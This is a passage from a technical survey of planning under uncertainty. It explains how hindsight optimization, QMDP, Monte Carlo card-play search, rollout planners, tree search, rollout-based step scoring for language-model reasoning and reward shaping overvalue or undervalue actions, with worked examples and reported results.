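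With a small sample of futures, the estimate can still fall below the true value by chance. Sampling more futures removes this error but not the gap between the two formulas. The gap can lead to a bad choice only when it is larger for a worse action.

### The hidden coin

Suppose an agent can either take a sure payment of 0.6 or enter a room and guess which way up a hidden coin lies. A correct guess pays 1 and a wrong one pays nothing, so entering is worth 0.5 on average. But the planner solves each sampled future with the coin's position given, and picks the correct guess every time. It therefore values entering at 1, and the agent enters instead of taking the 0.6.

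Once the agent is inside the room, the planner scores each guess separately over all the futures and correctly values both at 0.5. By then the agent can no longer take the sure payment, so replanning can't prevent the planning loss of 0.1.

The size of the overestimate can depend on how the program draws its random numbers. Suppose the coin is tossed after the guess, so the model gives each guess an even chance of winning. If the program draws a separate number for each guess, at least one guess wins in three-quarters of the futures, so entering scores 0.75 and the agent still enters. If the program uses the same number for both guesses, they win or lose together, so entering scores 0.5 and the agent takes the payment. Every policy has the same expected reward under both schemes, so an engineer could switch between them and change the surrogate objective without noticing.

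### Results against FF-Replan

Yoon and colleagues (2008) tested their planner, FF-Hindsight, on competition benchmarks and on probabilistically interesting problems. They report that it outperformed FF-Replan and several planners that reason about probabilities directly on many of these problems. They also studied when the method is guaranteed to reach the goal and when it goes wrong.

The inequality gives a sufficient condition for the planner to avoid mistakes. Suppose some policy is certain to reach the goal by a fixed deadline. Its first action then scores 1, so the planner can make a mistake only if a riskier action also scores 1. This cannot happen if every state from which success is uncertain has some futures in which no plan works. The climber problem meets this condition, but the coin room does not, because every future has a correct guess. If the sure payment were also 1, the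 two options would tie, and the planner might enter the room.

The guarantee also requires enough samples. If a risky action leads to a dead end in one future in a hundred, a sample of 30 futures has a 74 per cent chance of containing no dead end, and the risky action then looks safe.

Hindsight optimization takes much more computation than FF-Replan. With 5 actions, 4 outcomes per action and 30 futures, each decision takes 600 runs of the deterministic planner. Yoon, Ruml and colleagues reduced the number of runs in *Improving Determinization in Hindsight for Online Probabilistic Planning* by first planning from the current state in each future, then evaluating only the actions that begin one of those plans.

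They point out that this shortcut can discard the best action. Suppose one action always reaches the goal in two steps, while ten others each reach it in one step with probability 0.5 and otherwise lead to a dead end. In 1,023 of 1,024 equally likely futures, at least one of the ten works and gives a shorter plan than the safe action. With 30 futures, the planner therefore has a 97 per cent chance of never considering the safe action. The original method would score the safe action at 1 and each of the others at 0.5.

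Sampling can also miss rare outcomes that the agent needs. In the Zeno travel domain, the best policy repeats an action that seldom succeeds, so the sampled futures may contain no success. Yoon and colleagues therefore added a best-case plan to the average, weighted according to how likely that plan was to work. With these changes and by reusing earlier plans, the planner handled larger problems and was competitive with each competition's winner on that competition's problems.

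### Hidden states and QMDP

The same swap appears in a popular method for problems where the agent cannot see the whole state. Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling (1995), in *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments*, introduced it, and it goes by the name QMDP. The planner solves the problem as if the state were always visible. This gives Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. It then averages over its belief b:

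score of a = Σₛ b(s) Q(s, a)

Ross and colleagues explain that this assumes all uncertainty about the state disappears after one step. The resulting value is again never below the true value.

Under this assumption, the planner assigns no value to observations. If V(s) is the value of a visible state, the planner's expected value after its next action is Σₛ b(s) V(s). *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) notes that this sum is linear in the belief. The beliefs that could follow an observation average out to the belief before it, so the average of a linear function stays the same. An action that only gathers information therefore scores no higher than an action that has the same cost and does nothing.

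Suppose a lamp outside the coin room shows which side of the coin is up, and using it reduces the reward by 0.1. Using the lamp and then entering earns 0.9. QMDP scores using the lamp at 0.9 and entering at 1, so the agent enters without using the lamp and earns 0.5 on average, which makes the planning loss now 0.4.

Arora, Choudhury and Scherer (2018), in *Hindsight is Only 50/50*, argue that QMDP and hindsight planners never take purely informative actions. In one example, the tiger problem, an agent faces two doors with a tiger behind one of them. Opening the other door earns 100, opening the tiger's door earns nothing, and listening costs 1 and reveals where the tiger is. They conclude that such planners open a door at random and earn 50 on average, whereas listening first would earn 99.

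Their own formula gives a different result. Opening either door scores 50, but listening scores −1 + 100 = 99, because the planner assumes it will know where the tiger is after any action. So it listens, then opens the right door. This works only because listening has the smallest penalty of any action that delays opening a door. If the agent could also wait for a penalty of 0.5, waiting would score 99.5, and the agent would wait forever without learning anything.

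Arora and colleagues' conclusion does hold for planners that consider only actions that are best in some fully known state. These include the faster hindsight planner and programs that learn by copying an MDP planner's actions.

Their drone example counts as a failure even by the formula. In a slightly simplified version, a drone starts in the middle of a three-by-three grid, and a car is equally likely to be in any of the other eight cells. Each move costs 1, except a move that reaches the car, which earns 100. Climbing costs 2 and reveals where the car is. The drone may not return to the middle cell, and the search ends once its costs exceed 5.

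Climbing scores 97.5, but moving north scores 98 because the planner calculates values as if the drone will see the car afterwards. The drone therefore moves north without looking. In practice, climbing first earns 97.5 on average, while searching without climbing earns at most about 72.

### Strategy fusion in card games

Bridge programs often deal the unseen cards at random many times, find the best play for each deal with all the cards visible, and choose the card with the best average result. This method is called perfect information Monte Carlo search (PIMC). *GIB* (2011), which describes a leading program of this type, explains that the method never selects a play in order to gather information. It tends to delay important decisions, which sometimes yields information by accident, as in the tiger problem.

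Ian Frank and David Basin examined such methods in *Search in Games with Incomplete Information* (1996) and called the underlying error strategy fusion. The program combines the best strategies for different deals into one that no player could follow without knowing the deal.

*The αμ Search Algorithm for the Game of Bridge* (Cazenave and Ventos, 2019) discusses a hand in which two partners hold the ace, king, jack and ten of spades between them but not the queen. They can win all four spade tricks if they guess which opponent has the queen. The queen's location is known in every deal that PIMC samples, so PIMC counts four tricks as certain, although the chance of winning all four is only about 50 per cent. A good player would play other suits first to learn how the opponents' spades are likely to be distributed.

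When an opponent has to guess, the same error makes a program too pessimistic. *Perfect Information Monte Carlo with Postponing Reasoning* (Arjonilla, Saffidine and Cazenave, 2024) gives the example of a player who can leave with a payoff of −0.6 or play rock-paper-scissors for a win of 1 or a loss of −1. The player chooses first, but the opponent cannot see the choice. Playing is worth 0 if both players choose at random. PIMC assumes the opponent knows the choice and always wins, so it scores playing at −1 and leaves.

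These errors are common enough to matter in real card play. Frank, Basin and Matsubara (1998), in *Finding Optimal Strategies for Imperfect Information Games*, found that Monte Carlo sampling solved 66 per cent of a large set of bridge problems. A method that limits strategy fusion solved over 95 per cent and revealed five errors in the expert text that supplied the answers.

Even so, Cazenave and Ventos report that the best bridge and skat programs of 2019 used PIMC. Long, Sturtevant and colleagues used artificial games to investigate why it often plays well despite its faults, in *Understanding the Success of Perfect Information Monte Carlo Sampling*. Part of the reason may be that every trick reveals cards, so a program gains a lot of information without choosing plays for that purpose.

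A program can also postpone the assumption of perfect information. Arjonilla and colleagues search the first d moves with a method that must choose the same action in all situations the player cannot tell apart, and reveal the hidden information only afterwards. In the coin room, d = 2 covers both entering and guessing, so entering gets its true value of 0.5. In any finite game, a large enough d removes strategy fusion completely, but it makes the search need many more samples.

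### Sharing control of a robot

QMDP works well when useful information arrives whatever the agent does. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) uses it for a robot arm that a person steers with a joystick. The robot doesn't know which object the person wants, but each joystick movement gives it more evidence. Ignoring the value of information even helps here, because the robot never works against the person just to see how they react.

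The robot scores each movement by averaging over the possible goals, so it can help before it knows which one is right. In a feeding task, it turned the fork and moved it towards all the pieces of food. Another method waited until it was confident of a single goal, which took 29.4 seconds on average, and it helped for only 31 per cent of the time.

With QMDP, people finished both the feeding task and a simpler grasping task faster and with less joystick input. They preferred it for feeding but showed no clear preference for grasping. In a gift-wrapping task, where people worked alongside the robot, they spent less time idle and less time in collision with it. Results for total completion time were mixed, partly because the other method could use faster motion planners once it had selected a goal.

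### Between a fixed plan and perfect foresight

Some researchers treat planning as probabilistic inference. They build a model that gives more weight to runs with more reward, then use standard inference methods to choose actions. In *What type of inference is planning?*, Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues (2024) show that researchers have used this idea for several different calculations, which give different answers when outcomes are uncertain.

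One common calculation, marginal MAP, finds the fixed sequence of actions with the best average value over chance outcomes. Its value never exceeds that of the best policy, because a policy can react to what happens. Another, MAP, finds the single most favourable combination of actions and outcomes, weighing reward against probability. Its value never exceeds that of marginal MAP. If nothing is random, both give the same value as exact planning.

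Hindsight optimization errs in the opposite direction. The table compares the coin room with one where the agent sees the coin before guessing.

| Calculation | What later actions can depend on | Coin visible | Coin hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best fixed sequence | Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Best policy | What the agent has observed | 1 | 0.5 |
| Hindsight | The whole future | 1 | 1 |

A fixed-sequence planner treats both coins as hidden, while a hindsight planner treats both as visible. The fixed-sequence planner can therefore give up reward for certainty it doesn't need. In one test by Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, an agent could give up some reward to reduce its need to react to events. A fixed-sequence planner did so and earned 0.33, even though it replanned along the way. Their method, which approximates the best policy, kept that reward and earned 1.

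They also compared the calculations on 5,000 small random problems. Their method chose the best actions when outcomes were highly random, but it did worse than exact MAP and marginal MAP when outcomes were nearly certain, because its approximations then mattered more. They derived an upper bound for hindsight optimization that needs no sampling, and proved that their method gives a bound at least as tight for a particular risk-seeking utility function.

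### Adding a reward for information

A designer can also reward the agent directly for reducing its uncertainty. In *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for ρ-POMDPs*, Cooper and Velasquez (2026) added a bonus equal to the amount each observation is expected to reduce entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. They took the size of the bonus from active inference, a theory of perception and action, instead of tuning it for each task.

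The baseline for this agent was a planner that maximized only the task's reward. Unlike QMDP, the baseline handled observations correctly, so it valued information, but it looked only a few steps ahead. In Diagnosis, the agent can run tests before choosing among four conditions. In Bandit, it can inspect four options before picking one. Tiger is a version of the tiger problem in which listening is 85 per cent accurate. The table shows how often each agent chose correctly in 500 runs per setting.

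| Discount factor | Diagnosis, bonus | Diagnosis, reward only | Bandit, bonus | Bandit, reward only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 86.4% | 88.0% | 59.2% | 64.0% |
| 0.95 | 89.2% | 88.2% | 60.4% | 63.4% |
| 0.99 | 97.2% | 90.2% | 85.6% | 63.6% |
| 1.00 | 97.4% | 89.6% | 86.2% | 70.0% |

At discount factors of 0.90 and 0.95, the bonus no longer improved success. Both agents still gathered information, making about six observations in Diagnosis and two in Bandit. At 0.99, the agent with the bonus made about ten in Diagnosis and five in Bandit. In Tiger, which has only one way to gather information, both agents succeeded at least 99 per cent of the time at every discount factor.

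Cooper and Velasquez suggest that heavy discounting makes the effective horizon shorter than the number of observations the agent needs. But at a discount factor of 0.95 the effective horizon is 20 steps, and five observations were enough in Bandit. The loss from delay is a likelier explanation. In Bandit, the best option gives a reward of 10 and the others give 1, so an agent that is 60 per cent sure of the best one expects 6.4 from choosing it. Waiting another step reduces that by 0.32 at a discount factor of 0.95, but by only 0.06 at 0.99. The bonus for one inspection, which is 80 per cent accurate, is at most about 0.19, so it can outweigh the loss from waiting only at the higher discount factor.

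The bonus is itself a surrogate objective, and it can make an agent gather too much information. In a simpler task with a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, the agent with the bonus was right 97.1 per cent of the time, compared with 90.5 per cent for the reward-only planner. However, its total reward was lower, at 0.39 per run instead of 0.49, because of the penalties for its observations.

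## Scoring actions by simulating a simple policy

A rollout planner scores each action as if it will follow a simple fixed rule, called the base policy, for the rest of the task. It will in fact choose again at the next step, so it underrates the choices it will make later. A hindsight planner instead overrates its later choices, because it scores them as if it will know the future.

Bertsekas (2019), in *Multiagent Rollout Algorithms and Reinforcement Learning*, sets out the standard method:

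1. From the current state, simulate one of the available actions, then let the base policy make every later choice until the task ends.
2. Repeat this many times and average the total reward.
3. Do the same for every other available action.
4. Carry out the action with the highest average, observe what happens and start again.

With enough simulations, the average approaches

score of a = R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V_base(s′)

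This is the quantity inside Bellman's equation, except that V_base, the value of the next state under the base policy, replaces the value under the best policy, so the score never exceeds the action's true value.

Suppose the delivery robot's base policy is to take the ramp from the depot and leave the parcel with the porter at the loading bay. Rollouts then score the ramp at 7 and the stairs at 8, so the robot climbs the stairs. But if it had reached the bay, new rollouts there would have favoured going round, so the ramp was actually worth 8.5 to this planner. The ramp scored too low because the rollouts from the depot followed the base policy and left out the better choice the planner would have made at the bay.

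### Why the planner does at least as well as its base policy

The robot on the stairs still earns 8, compared with 7 for the base policy. If the scores are exact and the simulations run to the end of the task, a rollout planner does at least as well on average as its base policy from every state. *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* traces the main results of this kind for deterministic problems to a 1997 paper by Bertsekas, Tsitsiklis and Wu and a 1996 book by Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis.

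The proof works backwards from the end of the task, where neither policy can collect any more reward. Suppose the planner does at least as well as the base policy from every state with k steps left, and consider any state s with k + 1 steps left.

- The base policy's own action is one of those the planner scores, and its score is V_base(s). The highest score is therefore at least V_base(s).
- Each score assumes that the base policy takes over at the next state. The planner keeps choosing instead, and by assumption it earns at least as much from there. Its true expected reward is therefore at least the highest score.

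So the planner's average reward is at least as high as its estimate, which is at least as high as the base policy's average reward. In the coin room, by contrast, the hindsight planner estimated a reward of 1 but received 0.5.

The guarantee can hold even when the planner scores only a small fraction of the possible actions. Bertsekas considers a team of spiders chasing a fly, each with up to five possible moves. Ten spiders have almost 10 million joint moves, too many to score. If the planner instead chooses one spider's move at a time, assuming that the spiders it has not yet reached will follow the base policy, it needs only 50 scores and still does at least as well as the base policy. But it can miss improvements that need two changes at once. If two robots have to push a heavy door together and the base policy has neither of them push, changing one robot's action gains nothing, so neither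 ever pushes. Bertsekas expects such cases to be rare with simple base policies.

### Rollouts that are short or noisy

Cutting the simulations short can make the planner much worse than its base policy. Suppose the robot at the fork has a base policy that goes right, towards the distant reward of 10. Simulations that stop after five steps never reach that reward, so the planner goes left and earns 1.

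A terminal value at the end of each simulation limits the error from cutting the simulation short. Bhattacharya, Badyal and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for POMDP*, used such a planner for a simulated robot that inspects and repairs a pipeline. They show that if the terminal value differs from the base policy's true value by at most ε, the planner falls short of the base policy by at most 2ε/(1 − γ). This bound doesn't depend on the length of the simulations. However, simulating m steps after the first action discounts the terminal value's error by γᵐ⁺¹, so the same argument gives a tighter bound of 2γᵐ⁺¹ε/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, ε = 1 and m = 20, the bound falls from 20 to 2.2.

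Using too few simulations also breaks the guarantee. Suppose the base policy always picks an action that succeeds 60 per cent of the time, and the only alternative succeeds 50 per cent of the time. With ten simulations of each, the alternative scores higher in 25 per cent of decisions, and the planner then chooses a worse action than the base policy would. With 1,000 simulations of each, this almost never happens. *AlphaRank* (2024), which applies rollouts to finding the best of several options by repeated sampling, proves that a limited number of simulations guarantees improvement only with a certain probability. This probability tends to be higher when the base policy is better.

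Small errors in estimating the remaining cost can even stop a planner from finishing a task. Hansson and Wahlberg (2026), in *Occupation-Weighted Performance Bounds for Rollout Policies in Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, study planners that look one step ahead and then rely on such an estimate. If the estimate is off by at most ε and the planner reaches the goal, its average total cost exceeds the optimum by at most 2ε times the average number of steps it takes. When every step costs 1, the planner is guaranteed to reach the goal if the error is below one half, and this is the highest limit that guarantees it.

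For example, suppose an agent is two steps from the goal. Moving forward leaves one step to go and waiting leaves two. If the planner overestimates the first distance by half a step and underestimates the second by the same amount, both estimates are 1.5 steps, and the agent may wait forever. This cannot happen if the planner exactly simulates a base policy that reaches the goal, however slowly, because the planner is then guaranteed to do at least as well as that policy.

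### The corridor

Suppose a robot can take a sure reward of 0.1 or enter a corridor with five junctions, each with two doors. In the corridor, it earns 1 if it picks the right door at every junction and nothing otherwise. The base policy chooses doors at random, so it succeeds one time in 32, and rollouts give entering the corridor a score of 0.031. The robot therefore takes the 0.1 instead of the 1 it could have earned, a planning loss of 0.9.

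The same planner could guide the robot through the corridor. At the first junction, simulations through the correct door succeed one time in 16, and those through the wrong door never do. With 50 simulations per door, the robot would get through at least 95 per cent of the time. The robot stays outside because the planner scores entering as if the robot will choose doors at random once inside.

More simulations only make the estimate of 0.031 more accurate, and using fewer can help. With nine simulations of each action, a single lucky run raises the score for entering to 0.11, which is enough to make the robot enter, and this happens a quarter of the time. If the robot breaks ties at random, it earns about 0.22 on average, more than twice as much as a planner that maximizes the same surrogate objective exactly.

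The improvement guarantee still holds, since 0.1 is more than the base policy earns, but it does not limit how far the result can fall short of the best policy.

One remedy is to try every combination of the first few choices before the random simulation starts. With the first two doors chosen correctly, random choices finish the corridor one time in eight, which raises the score for entering to 0.125, so the robot goes in. Another remedy is to use the rollout planner itself as the base policy, which scores entering at close to 1. But then every simulated choice requires its own simulations. With five junctions, two doors at each and 50 simulations per door, a single run through the corridor takes 500 simulations. Bhattacharya and colleagues avoid this by training a neural network to imitate the rollout planner's choices, then using the network as the next base policy. Repeating this is an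 approximate form of policy iteration, a standard method that alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it.

### What tree search adds

Tree search changes the policy while the simulations are running. UCT records the results of early choices and uses more of the later runs to try those that did well. Once one run gets through the corridor, later runs tend to repeat its choices, and the average for entering climbs above 0.1. Nguyen and Ramanujan review the result that UCT finds the best action if it runs long enough, but add that in the worst case the required time grows faster than exponentially with depth.

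Orseau and Munos (2024), in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, analyse a bad case that resembles the corridor. In a version with twenty choices, the agent can leave at the first for a reward of 0.95, at the second for 0.90, and so on down to 0 at the last, or continue through all twenty for 1. Runs that leave later earn less, so the search keeps returning to the early exits. By their formula, a search like the one in the game program AlphaZero, with no initial preference between the two options, needs at least 2²⁵⁶ runs, or about 10⁷⁷, before it first reaches the reward of 1. (The paper gives an even larger number for this case.) Trying every sequence would take about a million runs.

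Leaving at once loses only 0.05 here, and the bound does not apply to a search that never revisits finished branches. Still, the example shows that tree search can take far longer than exhaustive search to correct a misleading score.

### When one step of improvement is enough

Rollouts had an early success in backgammon. Tesauro and Galperin (1996), in *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search*, added them to several programs, from one that moved at random to TD-Gammon, a neural network that played at an advanced level. They measured how many points each program's moves lost on average compared with the best move, using about 800 positions.

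| Base policy | Loss per move alone | Loss per move with rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 0.330 | 0.131 |
| Simple network with added noise | 0.067 | 0.018 |
| Simple network | 0.040 | 0.012 |
| Simple network with extra inputs | 0.029 | 0.007 |
| Small advanced network, rollouts cut at 11 steps | 0.015 | 0.003 |
| TD-Gammon, rollouts cut at 7 steps | 0.012 | 0.002 |

Rollouts removed 60 to 85 per cent of the loss. The last row may be too favourable, because TD-Gammon also produced the grades. Tesauro and Galperin estimated that the best human players would lose 0.005 to 0.006 per move.

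The results depended heavily on the base policy. When the base policy chose random moves, play with rollouts still lost more than three times as much per move as the simple network did without them. Better base policies also tended to improve by a larger proportion. *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* attributes large gains of this kind to a link with Newton's method, a way of solving equations that converges very quickly near the solution.

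The method took a lot of computation for its time. A position has about 20 legal moves, and the good ones often differ by only 0.01 points, so Tesauro and Galperin needed some 10,000 simulated games per move to tell them apart. Even after dropping unpromising moves early, the program made about a million base-policy decisions for each real one, and ran on a supercomputer. The large networks were too slow to play full games, so their simulations stopped early and used the network's estimate of the position where they stopped. This worked well, though it had no exact guarantee.

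Rollouts can also compensate for a base policy that ignores chance. Yoon and colleagues built a prototype on FF-Replan that scored each first action by the average number of steps to the goal. In the climber problem, suppose runs stop after 50 steps and FF-Replan uses the ladder once it is back in place. Climbing down at once then averages 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 50 = 20.6 steps, while calling for help takes 2, so the prototype calls for help. Yoon and colleagues attribute the prototype's gains on exploding blocks partly to its ability to avoid dead ends, but they give no figures.

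### Measuring how much lookahead a task needs

The corridor needs several steps of search before random simulations become informative, while many other tasks need only one. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) uses this difference to measure how difficult a task is. The measure is based on a simple algorithm, GORP, which tries every sequence of k actions, follows each with m random simulations, and keeps the first action of the best sequence. GORP then repeats the process for the next step.

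With A actions per step and tasks of T steps, GORP takes about T²Aᵏm simulated steps. Let mₖ be the smallest m that gives GORP at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy. The effective horizon is

H = minₖ ( k + log_A mₖ )

so the total is T²Aᴴ. Despite the name, H is unrelated to the 1/(1 − γ) steps of a discounted planner.

The corridor has six decisions, including whether to enter, and H = 5. If GORP tries every sequence of five decisions, one random simulation of each has a 50% chance of choosing the correct last door. In tasks where only one sequence earns any reward, H is always close to the length of that sequence.

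A long delay before the reward does not by itself raise H. Suppose the reward at the end of the corridor were 0.2 for each right door chosen. Random simulations would score entering at 0.5, the right first door at 0.6, and the wrong one at 0.4. The planner would make every choice correctly with k = 1, because each good choice raises the average even when the later choices are random.

To find out how common such tasks are, Laidlaw and colleagues built BRIDGE, a set of 155 deterministic problems from Atari games, the Procgen games and MiniGrid mazes. They listed every state of each problem, sometimes tens of millions, to calculate exact values. They then trained two standard deep reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and DQN, which use neural networks to learn from trial and error.

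In 104 of the 155 problems, always taking the action with the highest value under random play was optimal. PPO found an optimal policy within five million steps in 77 per cent of these problems, but in only 29 per cent of the rest. Across the problems that the algorithms solved, the number of steps predicted from H had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the number PPO needed and 0.74 with the number DQN needed. For PPO, the prediction was typically off by a factor of 31, and the general worst-case bound by a factor of 72 billion. H also predicted with 86 per cent accuracy whether each algorithm would succeed.

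The measure was less reliable for predicting the effect of reward shaping, which adds intermediate rewards to speed up learning. The measure's correlation with the change in training time was 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN, while an older measure reached 0.70 for DQN. H also doesn't account for an algorithm's ability to apply what it learns in one state to similar ones, and calculating it requires a full table of the problem.

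In *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023) added randomness to the same problems by repeating the previous action 25 per cent of the time. In more than half of them, always taking the action that would be best if all later actions were random still earned at least 95 per cent of the optimal return. Their algorithm, which learns the values of random play and then improves them for a few steps, found an optimal policy in 85 per cent of the problems that both PPO and DQN solved, and in none of the problems that both failed to solve.

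### Scoring steps of reasoning in language models

Developers now use rollouts to judge the intermediate steps of a language model's solution. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes the usual method. A model called the completer continues the solution N times from a given step, and if M of the continuations reach the correct answer, the step scores M/N. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) calls this soft estimation and contrasts it with hard estimation, which accepts a step if at least one continuation succeeds.

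Like any rollout score, this measures how well the completer does from that point, not whether the step is correct. Suppose a correct step leaves three more to do. A completer that gets each one right 90 per cent of the time scores the step at 0.73, while one that gets each right half the time scores it at 0.125. With eight continuations, the weaker completer has a 34 per cent chance of failing every time, in which case hard estimation marks the correct step as wrong. A strong completer can cause the opposite error. If it repairs a mistake in 20 per cent of its continuations, at least one of eight succeeds 83 per cent of the time, so hard estimation usually marks the mistaken step as correct.

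Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) measured the consequences in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. They trained models to score steps using labels from rollouts, from a language model that judged each step directly, or from people. They then tested whether each model could find the first error in a solution and pick the best of eight answers. The error-finding scores below combine success on flawed solutions with success on sound ones.

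| Source of labels | Solutions | Finding errors, easy problems (GSM8K) | Finding errors, hard problems (Omni-MATH) | Picking the best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 74.0 | 19.8 | 65.9% |
| Language-model judge | 860,000 | 60.9 | 36.1 | 65.3% |
| People | 264,000 | 68.2 | 44.3 | 64.9% |

Rollout labels worked best on easy problems, where a completer seldom fails after a correct step, and worst on hard ones. They were also slightly better for picking answers, which makes sense because they estimate the chance of a correct answer. But those differences were small, and taking the most common of the eight answers did better than all three, at 66.2 per cent. Zhang and colleagues also trained a model on only the solutions where the rollouts and the judge agreed on where the error was. This meant discarding about 60 per cent of the data, but the model found errors about as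 well as the one trained on all the judge's labels.

Because the scores depend on the completer, they may not carry over to another model. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that labels of this kind do not generalize beyond the policy that produced the samples. *ProcessThinker* (2026), which trains models to reason about video, uses the model's own continuations and rewards a solution by how often the model can finish correctly from each step, averaged over the steps. This fits the score to the model being trained, but a step with a mistake still scores high if the model usually corrects it later.

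A raw score also gives credit for an easy starting point. If the completer solves a problem 90 per cent of the time, a step that merely restates the question scores 0.9, while a step that raises the chance of success on a hard problem from 0.1 to 0.4 scores only 0.4. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) describes a method that adds a progress term, which is the change in a separate reference model's chance of success from one step to the next. If the reference model had the same success rates as the completer, this term would be 0 for the restatement and 0.3 for the useful step. But the term depends on the reference model, and would be zero for every step if that model always solved the problem or never did.

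## Compensating for a short horizon

Rollouts extend each simulation towards the end of the task. When that takes too much computation, a designer can keep the search short and change inputs such as the terminal value, the reward, the discount factor or the forecasts.

### Better values where the search stops

The two-step planner at the depot undervalued the ramp because it assigned no value to anything beyond its second step. If the designer supplies the true values of the lobby (10) and the loading bay (9), one step of lookahead is enough to score the ramp correctly, at 8.5. Rough values can also work. If the lobby's value is right, the robot takes the ramp as long as the estimate for the bay is above 8.

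Early chess programs mainly counted pieces, but later game programs learned their terminal values from experience. DeepMind had AlphaZero play against itself and trained a neural network to predict the result from each position. When the search reaches a new position, it uses the network's prediction instead of playing the game out, much as TD-Gammon's shortened rollouts did.

Learned values do the same job in model predictive control. Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use one to steer simulated robots around obstacles. A neural network proposes each action, and a safety check simulates what would happen if a backup policy, such as braking, took over afterwards. If braking would come too late, an older method hands control to the backup policy, so the robot may simply stop in front of the obstacle. The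 new method instead plans n steps ahead:

maximize r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿ Q(sₙ, aₙ)

The planner considers only plans from which the backup policy could still bring the robot to safety. In one illustration, two ways around an obstacle look equally good within the horizon, but a puddle beyond it makes the right-hand way worse. Q, the network's estimate of all later reward, takes the puddle into account, so the robot goes left.

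On 13 test problems, the safety check intervened 76 per cent less often than with the older method, and total reward was 29 per cent higher. These figures don't show how much of the gain came from Q, because the older method did no planning during recovery.

A planner with exact terminal values can still choose poorly if the search above them is inaccurate. In *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis tested a planner that sampled only two outcomes per action. It moved through small mazes with pits, where one move in five slipped sideways. With exact values at the end of the search, it performed better looking one step ahead than three.

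The planner picks the highest of several noisy estimates, which tends to be too high. Suppose two actions each pay 1 or 0 with equal probability, so both are worth 0.5. If the planner averages two samples of each, the higher average has an expected value of about 0.69. Each extra step of lookahead adds another round of such errors.

### Potential-based reward shaping

A designer can also supply the missing information through the reward. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed how to do this without changing which policy is best. The designer gives every state a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is usually a guess at how promising the state is. The reward for moving from s to s′ then becomes

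r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains the potential of each state it enters and pays it back when it leaves. Over H steps, the potentials of all the states in between cancel, and the total is

(original reward over H steps) + γᴴΦ(s_H) − Φ(s₀)

The last term is the same for every plan, because all plans start in s₀. Over the full task, the middle term disappears, because γᴴ shrinks to zero in an endless discounted task, and the designer sets the potential of the final state to zero in a task that ends. Shaping therefore adds the same constant to every policy's value and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

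If the planner stops after H steps, the middle term remains, and it has exactly the form of a terminal value. Sorg and colleagues prove that every terminal value has a potential that leads to the same choices, and vice versa.

For the robot at the fork, the left path gives a reward of 1 at step 2 and the right path gives 10 at step 8. If the designer assigns a potential of 5 to every state on the right path and 0 to every other state, a planner with a five-step horizon scores right at 5 and left at 1, so it goes right. An eight-step planner still scores right at 10, because the last step subtracts the 5 that the robot gained on entering the path.

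If the designer gave a reward of 5 for entering the right path and subtracted nothing for leaving it, a robot that could turn back would collect more reward by going in and out forever than by finishing.

### Blending a heuristic with a lower discount

Shaping alone doesn't shorten the problem for an agent that learns by trial and error. The agent still optimizes with the original discount factor, so it still has to work out the effects of its actions over the whole task. Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, therefore lower the discount factor and use a heuristic to replace what the lower discount removes. The heuristic h(s) is a guess at the optimal value of each state. With a mixing coefficient λ between 0 and 1, the agent solves a new problem in which

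new reward = r(s, a) + (1 − λ) γ E[h(s′)]

new discount factor = λγ

If the discount factor is read as the probability that the world survives each step, lowering it adds a probability of 1 − λ that the agent stops after a step it survives. When it stops this way, it receives the heuristic value h(s′) instead of nothing. The agent solves the original problem when λ = 1, and when λ = 0 it looks one step ahead and relies on the heuristic for everything after that. If h is exact, every λ gives the same values as the original problem.

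Suppose the designer of the robot at the fork uses a discount factor of 0.99, but the robot plans with 0.5. Without a heuristic, left scores 0.5 and right only 0.08. If the heuristic h is 5 along the right path and 0 elsewhere, right scores 4.9, and the robot correctly goes right even though h is little more than half the true value.

For a heuristic, ranking states well matters more than estimating their values accurately. Cheng and colleagues illustrate this with a chain of ten states, in which a short-sighted policy misses the best reward. They tried two heuristics, the values of that policy and those of a policy that moves at random. The random policy earns even less from the starting state, but its values rise and fall along the chain much as the optimal values do. With λ = 0.5, only the random policy's values led to the optimal policy.

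Since a bad heuristic can mislead the agent, they raise λ towards 1 as the agent gains experience. The agent then depends less and less on the heuristic and ends up optimizing the original objective. They report that this sped up several learning algorithms on simulated robots and computer games. (With h = 0, the method is the lower discount that can reduce overfitting.)

### Giving the planner a different reward

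Potential-based shaping only allows changes that leave the best policy the same. But a limited planner won't find the best policy anyway, so the designer may do better with a reward that would mislead an ideal planner. Sorg, Singh and Lewis call the search for such a reward the optimal reward problem:

R* = argmax over R of E[ designer's return | the planner maximizes R ]

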